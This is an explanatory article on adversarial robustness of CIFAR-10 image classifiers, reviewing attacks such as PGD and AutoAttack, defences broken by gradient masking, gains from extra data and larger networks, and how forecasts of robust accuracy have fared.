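# Forecasts of adversarial robustness and how they have fared

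## What robust accuracy measures and how its progress can be forecast

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give the right answer when someone alters its input to mislead it. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "frog" or "truck". The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network labels about 95% of the unmodified test images correctly. If an attacker can shift every colour value by up to about 3% of its range, the same network labels none of them correctly, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench. The best networks listed there, trained specifically to resist such attacks, still label a little over 70% correctly. Most forecasts of adversarial robustness are forecasts of the best networks' accuracy under attack.

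### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such inputs exist by considering a linear classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each colour value by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. With n values and an average weight of size m, this shifts the score by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. If colour values run from 0 to 1, taking ε = 0.031 and m = 0.01 gives a shift of about 0.95. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and would typically shift the score by only 0.017 if the weights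 were all equally large. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

Without limits on the attack, the attacker could replace the frog with a truck. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and which changes the attacker may make. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. They also point out that without a threat model a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false, which is also true of a forecast.

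On CIFAR-10 the standard threat model is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 192 to 208. That gives 17 whole-number settings per value and 4,913 possible colours for the pixel. The whole image has roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions (fewer if some values are less than 8 steps from 0 or 255). Measuring robustness is difficult mostly because nobody can test them all.

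Researchers chose the budget for convenience, assuming that so small a change never alters what the picture shows, though later work disputes this. The budget also leaves out many other changes, such as rotations or stickers on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. They study the problem partly because it exposes a large gap between people and machines on tasks where their ordinary accuracy is nearly the same.

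### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs that are generated afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem of minimising the expected worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

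Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $\theta$ the network's weights. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$ low even after that change. If the expression came close to zero, no permitted attack would succeed.

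No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random permitted change and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. PGD moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction, and "proj" pulls back any value that has left the budget. For example, the earlier red value of 120 might have a random start at 123 and a step of 2. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128.

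A local search like this may not find anything near the true worst case. To investigate, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not exclude rare, isolated changes to an image that do far more damage.

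As a rule of thumb, the method takes roughly ten times as much compute per training step as ordinary training, so a given computing budget allows far fewer steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured compute in units of one forward pass, meaning one run of the network on a batch of images. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Each PGD step takes two units, because its backward pass computes gradients for the image but not for the weights, and the usual ten steps take 20. Their recipe's loss compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, so it needs one more pass on the clean image and six units for the weight update. The total is 27 units, nine times that of an ordinary step. With the plain loss written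 above, the total is 23 units, or nearly eight times.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds instead.

Researchers report robust accuracy as the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This figure is an upper bound, because an attack they didn't try might cause more errors. It can change a lot with the attacker's effort. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

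Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters the classification. The proof is usually a computed limit on how far the network's outputs can move. Images on which the proof fails may still be safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to make proofs easy. At the 8/255 budget, its certified accuracy was 35.84% and its accuracy under attack was 36.69%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, with only 85 of 10,000 images undecided. They also trained a second network of the same design by adversarial training alone. Its accuracy under attack was higher, at 41.99%, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first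 ten images within 1,000 seconds each. That network's true robust accuracy could in principle lie almost anywhere below 42%.

Other training methods show the same pattern. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared six certified training methods at this budget and found that certified accuracy was 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points below accuracy under attack. For the two adversarial training methods they included, certified accuracy was close to zero. For a fixed network, a better attack can only lower the recorded robust accuracy and a better verifier can only raise the certified accuracy, so a forecast has to specify which measure it is about.

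### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An upper bound on robust accuracy is only as good as the attack used to obtain it, so comparing defences required a common attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why plain PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. Its fixed step size does not suit every network, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes flat when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can reduce the computed gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

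Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, using cross-entropy;
- the same search with a loss built from ratios of differences between output scores, which rescaling cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, 5,000 times per image.

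AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They presented it as a minimum test, not a definitive one. In a demonstration on 50 images by Croce and colleagues on the RobustBench project page, a well-known robust model has an accuracy of 58% under ordinary PGD, 54% after AutoAttack's first component and 52% after its second.

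The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack for its standard score. To qualify, a network must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). Defences that break these conditions often only make gradients hard to follow, and no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. An entry also needs a public paper. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, still drew its models from this leaderboard, which then listed 98 models for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024.

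The leaderboard has two robustness columns, and the difference matters for anyone betting on it. "AutoAttack" is the score from the standard test. "Best known" is the lowest score from any evaluation, including adaptive attacks designed for one particular defence. For most models the columns agree or differ by a few hundredths of a point, but some gaps are much larger. One 2021 defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but images made to fool the older network it was built on also fooled it, and its best known score is 64.20%. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts. After that case, they added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved.

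RobustBench ranks models by its "best known" robust accuracy column. In the April 2026 version, the model with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, ranked second because a stronger attack had reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The leader had 73.71% in both columns. Both 75.28% and 73.71% were therefore defensible answers to a question about "the top robust accuracy on RobustBench".

### Kinds of forecast

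The simplest forecast extends a line through past records. In October 2020, a forecaster could have drawn a line from the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues to the new record of 65.87%, a gain of about 6.5 points a year. Extending that line puts the record near 90% by the summer of 2024. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a more careful forecaster would extend the line in log-odds, the logarithm of successes over failures, which gives about 84%. The record that summer was 73.71%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 8 points, less than either line. Two points make a crude trend, but the exercise suggests that an extrapolation should count as successful if the later record falls inside an error band stated in advance and the extrapolation is more accurate than a forecast of no change.

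A forecaster can also run many small experiments, fit a formula that links accuracy to model size, data and compute, and use it to predict the result of a larger run. The formula can then be tested on runs that were not used to fit it. Bartoldson and colleagues left out every run trained on images from two of their seven image generators. But the quality of those two generators fell within the range covered by the other five, so this only tested whether the formula could interpolate. A harder and more informative test is to predict the result of a run much larger than any used in the fit, before anyone trains it. The limiting accuracy that such a formula implies for infinite compute is even harder to check, because no experiment can use infinite compute.

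Theory can also predict a ceiling on robust accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) derives a limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 from the error that no classifier can avoid because the classes overlap. The paper compares this limit with a best published result of 62.84% in 2023. Mao and colleagues list the same figure for the smaller budget of 2/255, so the ceiling most likely refers to that budget. Melis and colleagues have since reached 65.08% there, about 2.4 points below the ceiling. A valid certified accuracy above the ceiling would refute it, or at least its assumptions about the data. Mao and colleagues report 72.41% under AutoAttack at 2/255 for an adversarially trained network, but this does not refute the ceiling because an attack-based score is only an upper bound on the network's true robustness.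 A ceiling that survives is useful only if it is tight, since a limit of 100% would survive too.

Finally, one can ask people for forecasts. A forecaster states a probability distribution, for example a 10% chance that the record on a given date is below 70% and a 50% chance that it is below 75%. A single outcome cannot show such a forecast to be right or wrong, so judges score it. A common rule for yes-or-no questions squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Over many questions, judges can also check calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Robustness questions tend to share a benchmark and a few years of history, so forecast errors on them tend to be correlated, and a handful of questions is weak evidence about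 anyone's skill.

### Calendar time and compute

A trend line through leaderboard records, or a forecaster's probability distribution, describes robustness over calendar time, so it combines the effects of better methods, more data, bigger budgets and the number of people still interested in the benchmark. A fitted formula usually describes how robustness changes with compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), with the training method held fixed.

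Progress per unit of compute can differ from progress on the leaderboard, even within a single paper. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the robustness of an earlier leading model with 20% fewer training FLOPs. They then used more compute to set a new record, three points higher, and the leaderboard shows only that higher score.

Turning a compute forecast into a date therefore also requires guessing how fast spending on this particular problem will grow and how fast methods will improve. Suppose a formula predicts that reaching some target will take a thousand times today's compute. If budgets double every year and methods don't improve, the target is ten years away. If efficiency also doubles every year, it is five years away. If laboratories lose interest in CIFAR-10 and budgets stop growing, they may never reach the target, even if the formula is correct.

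## Announced defences and failed re-tests, 2013 to 2018

In the early 2010s researchers generally assumed that a network that labelled test images well would also tolerate tiny changes to them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) expected the same, since a small change cannot turn one object into another. They then searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every image they tried on every network they studied. On MNIST handwritten digits, adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as large, which made the digits barely readable, still left about half of them correctly classified.

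"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random testing almost never hits, although one lies near almost every image. If so, a trainer could search for these examples and add them to the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way mislabelled fewer than 1.2% of test digits, against 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. The test digits were unmodified, so the result was no evidence that the new network would withstand a new attack.

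A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pockets explanation in favour of their linear one and wrote, "We regard the knowledge of this flaw as an opportunity to fix it." Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is in effect a single PGD step as large as the whole budget. Training on images altered by this attack cut the error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured the improvement with the same one-step attack they had trained against. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained against this attack with a large budget overfitted to its narrow range of changes and had no resistance to PGD.

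Mądry and colleagues were optimistic about their own method. In their 2017 abstract they called robustness against a well-defined class of attackers "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models", and in the introduction they wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". They conceded that their CIFAR-10 results were "still far from satisfactory", but concluded that more work in the same direction "will lead to adversarially robust networks for this dataset". That conclusion is a forecast, unlike the abstract's more limited claim of a step towards full resistance, but it can't be scored because it has no date or threshold. They also expected larger networks to help, and later records support this.

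### Gradient masking

Many later defences seemed to do better than adversarial training, often because they disabled the attack used to test them. A defence causes gradient masking if it deprives PGD and similar attacks of a useful gradient without removing the model's errors.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), shows how this happens. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes 1111110000. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 0.031 can raise 0.68 to 0.711, which crosses the threshold at 0.7 and gives 1111111000. Enough such changes can change the label. But a very small change to 0.68 doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. Plain PGD therefore stays where it started, and the tester counts the image as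 safe.

The designers of thermometer encoding knew that plain PGD would not work against it, so they built a special attack for encoded inputs. Under that attack, the encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, and 80% when combined with adversarial training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used a simpler attack, which computed the network's output with the real encoding but treated each jump from 0 to 1 as a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but points in roughly the right direction, which is enough over many steps. Accuracy fell to 0% with the encoding alone and to 30% with the encoding and adversarial training combined. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves well above 30%.

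The same trick works on defences that clean up an image before classifying it. If $g$ is the clean-up step and $f$ the classifier, $g(x)$ is close to $x$ by design, so an attacker can treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In practice the attacker cleans the image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the original.

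Randomness can also mask gradients. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random on every run, so the gradient from one run mostly reflects which neurons happened to be off. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step, took many steps, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

Long computations are another cause. PixelDefend repeatedly runs a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby. A gradient that passes through so many stages is a product of many factors, so it tends to vanish or explode. The designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and computationally demanding. Athalye and colleagues carried out the attack by using an approximate gradient for the clean-up stage.

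### The re-test of ICLR 2018

ICLR 2018 was "teeming with defense methods", according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Athalye and colleagues examined nine accepted papers that argued for robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed security only against less informed attackers. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen, and published the results in February 2018, before the conference met.

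| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

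The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the attack budgets differ. Defense-GAN, which resembles PixelDefend, was the only one partly rather than fully broken, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The seven also include a method for detecting adversarial examples, whose inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had never intended it as a defence.

The designers could have noticed some of these problems. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Yet in tests by the designers of thermometer encoding, images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack using full knowledge of the defended network cut it only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, random guessing that finds errors the gradient attack missed, and an attack that fails on some images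 even when it can change them without limit.

### Why adversarial training held up

The network of Mądry and colleagues shows none of these signs. Its accuracy fell as PGD took more steps. It kept 64.2% accuracy on images that PGD had made to fool an independently trained copy, and only 45.8% when PGD attacked the network itself, as it should, since a direct attack should be stronger than a transferred one. Adversarial training adds nothing to the network that blocks the gradient, and a tester who later uses an attack similar to the one in training finds comparatively few new errors. How well the defence holds up depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell to 30% accuracy because its designers had trained it against their own, weaker attack.

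Mądry and colleagues also tested their claim publicly by releasing their code and inviting others to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A large drop in accuracy under a new gradient attack would have refuted their conjecture about PGD. By 2020, as Croce and colleagues noted, the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 challenge differed by only 0.03 points. Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on both networks and measured robust accuracy of 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 89.62% and 47.04% they list as originally reported. A loss of three points after three years of attacks is a good result for the conjecture. RobustBench still lists the 44.04%, and the measured record for CIFAR-10 starts with that figure.

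### The same failures after 2018

Designers responded to the re-test by trying harder to break their own defences. The share who tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, one for each idea they judged distinct, and reported on all of them regardless of the outcome. They broke all thirteen and found that most added no robustness over a baseline model.

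Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it, or had maximised a loss that could be high even when the model still classified the input correctly. Some had combined their idea with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no fixed procedure can replace an attack designed by hand.

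One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the image make the network's output change abruptly. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, and an adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

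The bottom of the RobustBench table contains several more extreme cases. Just above the undefended network are four defences that classify roughly 90% of unmodified images correctly:

| Defence | Where it appeared | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularization | preprint, 2020 | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the hidden space | ICCV 2019 | 89.16% | 0.28% |
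| Jacobian adversarial regularization | ICLR 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR | preprint, 2020 | 91.03% | 0.00% |

The two conference papers had passed peer review with reported robust accuracies of 32.32% and 15.5%. All four appeared after the 2018 re-test had shown what to look for. Croce and Hein tested another network, whose designers had reported 31.4%. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, it kept 89.48% accuracy, which would have made it the most robust CIFAR-10 model by a wide margin. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% when they switched to the loss that ignores the scale of the output scores.

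### Prizes and contests

In September 2018, two Google researchers announced a contest to build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and never makes a confident mistake, whatever picture of a bird or bicycle an attacker submits (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). The attacker could use photographs, 3D renderings or any other images, as long as human judges agreed unanimously on what each image showed. The classifier could abstain when unsure, but on no more than 20% of a set of ordinary images.

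In the accompanying paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) offered half of the prize pool to the first defence that went unbroken for 90 days. A single confident error would count as a break. They acknowledged that the field's slow progress might lead people to think the goal hopeless, but they disagreed.

A warm-up with three fixed attacks preceded the main contest. One of Google's baseline networks scored 1.6% and 4.0% on the two attacks that altered individual pixels. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three. This was limited evidence of general robustness, because Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to fit the fixed attacks without resisting others.

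The organisers wrote on the project's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The notice is still there, and the code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* on Good First Issue, a listing of open-source projects. The contest apparently never opened, so the fact that nobody won the 90-day prize is little evidence for or against the optimists.

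Other contests of the period are even less useful for judging forecasts. The stated aim of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* was to "facilitate measurable progress towards robust machine vision models". But it and a similar contest in 2017 had fixed deadlines, so, as Croce and colleagues point out, they could only identify the best defences at the time.

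### Forecasting from reported figures

The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8% in mid-2017 and 80% at ICLR 2018, but the true value of the second figure was at most 30%. A forecaster who trusted both figures in the spring of 2018 and drew a straight line through them would have predicted 100% before the end of that year. A line in log-odds would have given about 96% by the spring of 2019. In April 2026, no model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy as high as 74%.

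Subtracting a typical error from each reported figure would not have fixed this, because the errors varied too much. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at the standard budget, the median network lost about four points under AutoAttack, but nine lost more than eleven points and the worst lost forty. These losses are milder than the re-tests by Athalye and Tramèr suggest, partly because AutoAttack is not tailored to each defence and partly because many of the 25 networks used variants of adversarial training.

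The large errors were also concentrated among the highest reported figures, because a badly tested defence is more likely to have a very high figure. Errors there most distort a trend line based on record results. Among those 25 networks, four of the five with the highest reported robust accuracy lost more than 20 points when re-tested. The apparent leader fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, which put it behind the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. The exception, an adversarially trained network that used extra data, fell from 62.5% to 59.53% and was the real leader.

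A forecaster therefore has to estimate the trend from re-tested figures, which only become available later. In the spring of 2018, only Mądry and colleagues' result had held up under re-testing at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, and one result was not enough to estimate a trend.

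## Gains from more data and larger networks, 2018 to 2023

By the end of 2023 the CIFAR-10 record at the standard budget had risen from 44.04% to 71.07%. All the record-setting networks used adversarial training. Researchers made the gains by changing the loss, the training images, the size of the network and how they averaged its weights. One theory from the same period predicted that robust learning needs far more images than ordinary learning, and another that it needs far larger networks.

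### TRADES and early stopping

The first large gain after 2017 came with a new loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into those on images it misclassifies even without an attack and those on images it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Reducing one part can increase the other. Suppose images are points on a line and the true label switches after every stretch of length ε. An attacker who can move a point by ε can always change the answer of a classifier that labels every point correctly. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its errors.

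Their method, TRADES, lets the trainer choose the balance:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. In the second, $D$ measures how far an attack can shift the network's output probabilities, and β sets the weight given to that shift. On a small network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

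With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. RobustBench lists 53.08%, about nine points above the 2017 figure. (They used a budget of 0.031, very slightly below 8/255.)

Most of those nine points probably did not come from the loss. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy under attack of 50.80% for plain adversarial training and 51.91% for TRADES, using the same network design. Both runs used early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when accuracy under attack on held-out images was highest. Early stopping helps because adversarial training overfits. Partway through, accuracy under attack starts to fall on new images while it keeps rising on the training images.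 RobustBench also lists a 2020 network, from a paper on this overfitting, that scored 53.42% with the original loss and early stopping, but it was twice as wide as the TRADES network.

### A prediction that robust learning needs more images

The same overfitting had led to a prediction in April 2018. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that classified nearly all CIFAR-10 training images correctly even under attack. Its accuracy on test images was 87% without an attack and only 47% with one. They suggested that the dataset's 50,000 training images might be too few to train a standard network robustly.

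They supported this with a proof for a simplified kind of data. There are two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each "image" is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z, \qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$$

Here θ is the unknown centre of the positive class, $z$ is random noise and $c$ is a small constant. Each of the $d$ numbers in $x$ contains a signal of about 1 and much larger noise. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get an estimate $w$ of θ, and classifies a new $x$ by the sign of its inner product with $w$. A single training example is enough for an error rate below 1%, because the weak signals in all $d$ numbers add up to about $d$.

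As with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, an attacker who can change every number by ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$. After one example those entries are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is about $\varepsilon d\sigma$, which can easily exceed $d$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, the signal then wins if

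$$\varepsilon\, d\, \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant multiple of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples is enough, for $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter. They also proved that, under attack, no learning method does much better than guessing with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, quadrupling the number of values in each image therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed, while ordinary learning still needs only one example.

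The gap depends on the data. In a second model, where every pixel is either black or white, rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two undoes the attack completely, so one training example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues thought this explained why MNIST, which is nearly black and white, had been so much easier than CIFAR-10. They also said the bound might not apply to real photographs if the noise were smaller than in the model or if the learner had built-in knowledge about images.

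### Half a million unlabelled images

Labelled images are expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the additional examples in Schmidt and colleagues' model need no labels. A classifier trained on the few labelled examples is accurate enough on clean data to label the rest.

They then tried this on CIFAR-10, taking extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself was selected. After removing near-copies of the test images, they used a selection network to pick the 50,000 pictures most likely to belong to each class. They labelled these 500,000 pictures with an ordinary classifier that had 96.0% accuracy, then used TRADES to train a new network on them and the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The new network's accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, compared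 with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. On RobustBench, the figures are 59.53% and 53.08%, a gain of 6.45 points with a slightly smaller network.

This supports the prediction that more data would help, which Schmidt and colleagues had made a year earlier. It is weaker evidence that robust learning is especially hungry for data. At first sight the contrast is striking, since the same 500,000 pictures raised an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. But that classifier had only 4% of images left to get right. The extra pictures removed about 10% of its errors, and about 14% of the errors under attack by RobustBench's figures. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 unlabelled images to robust training. Accuracy under attack rose from 75.3% to 86.0% and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1%, which means that both kinds of error fell by a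 little under half. (With true labels instead of guessed ones, accuracy under attack was 86.4%, so the labels hardly mattered.)

Schmidt and colleagues had run a more direct test, training models on SVHN subsets of increasing size. Accuracy on clean images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. Neither group tested the $\sqrt{d}$ rule itself, which would require varying the number of values per image, so it remains a result about the simplified data.

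Carmon and colleagues found that the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of all 500,000. They thought the benefit probably levelled off near 500,000 for their network and computing budget, and they expected that point to rise as computing power grew and training methods improved. At first it did not rise. When Gowal and colleagues used a million images from the same collection instead of 500,000, accuracy under attack fell from 59.12% to 58.89%, apparently because the additional images were less likely to show any of the ten classes.

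### Larger networks and averaged weights

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out which changes to adversarial training helped. One of the most useful was weight averaging: the trainer keeps a running average of the weights over the course of training and uses it, instead of the final weights, as the finished network. They also replaced the usual activation function, the simple nonlinear step between layers, with a smoother one called Swish. These are the gains on a network of 36 million parameters, in percentage points:

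| Change | CIFAR-10 images only | With 500,000 outside images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| Swish activation | +0.80 | +1.13 |

Network size mattered more than any of these changes. With all of them combined and outside images included, the 36-million-parameter network scores 62.76% on RobustBench and one with 267 million parameters scores 65.87%. That 3.1-point difference is about half of the improvement over Carmon and colleagues. The outside images were still the largest single factor, since the same large network trained without them reached only 57.14%.

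In the same study, a large network trained with MART, another variant of the loss, kept 71.08% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks that Gowal and colleagues used for their final figures. Had they relied on the weaker test, they would have reported a false record in 2020, higher than any "best known" score on RobustBench until 2024.

### Generated images

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) studied how much more robustness they could get from the original 50,000 training images, without outside photographs. Three earlier papers, including one by Gowal and colleagues, had found that altering the training images beyond simple shifts and flips did not improve robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it did when combined with weight averaging. Averaging helps most when accuracy under attack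 stays steady late in training, and an alteration called CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, prevents the usual decline. CutMix raised accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 60.07%.

They gained more from new images made by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They trained the model only on CIFAR-10, so it used no outside photographs. Training with its images gave an accuracy of 63.58%, and adding CutMix raised this to 64.20%. They set the overall record of 66.56% by using outside photographs instead of generated images, again with CutMix. This was only 0.69 points higher than Gowal and colleagues had achieved with a network of the same size.

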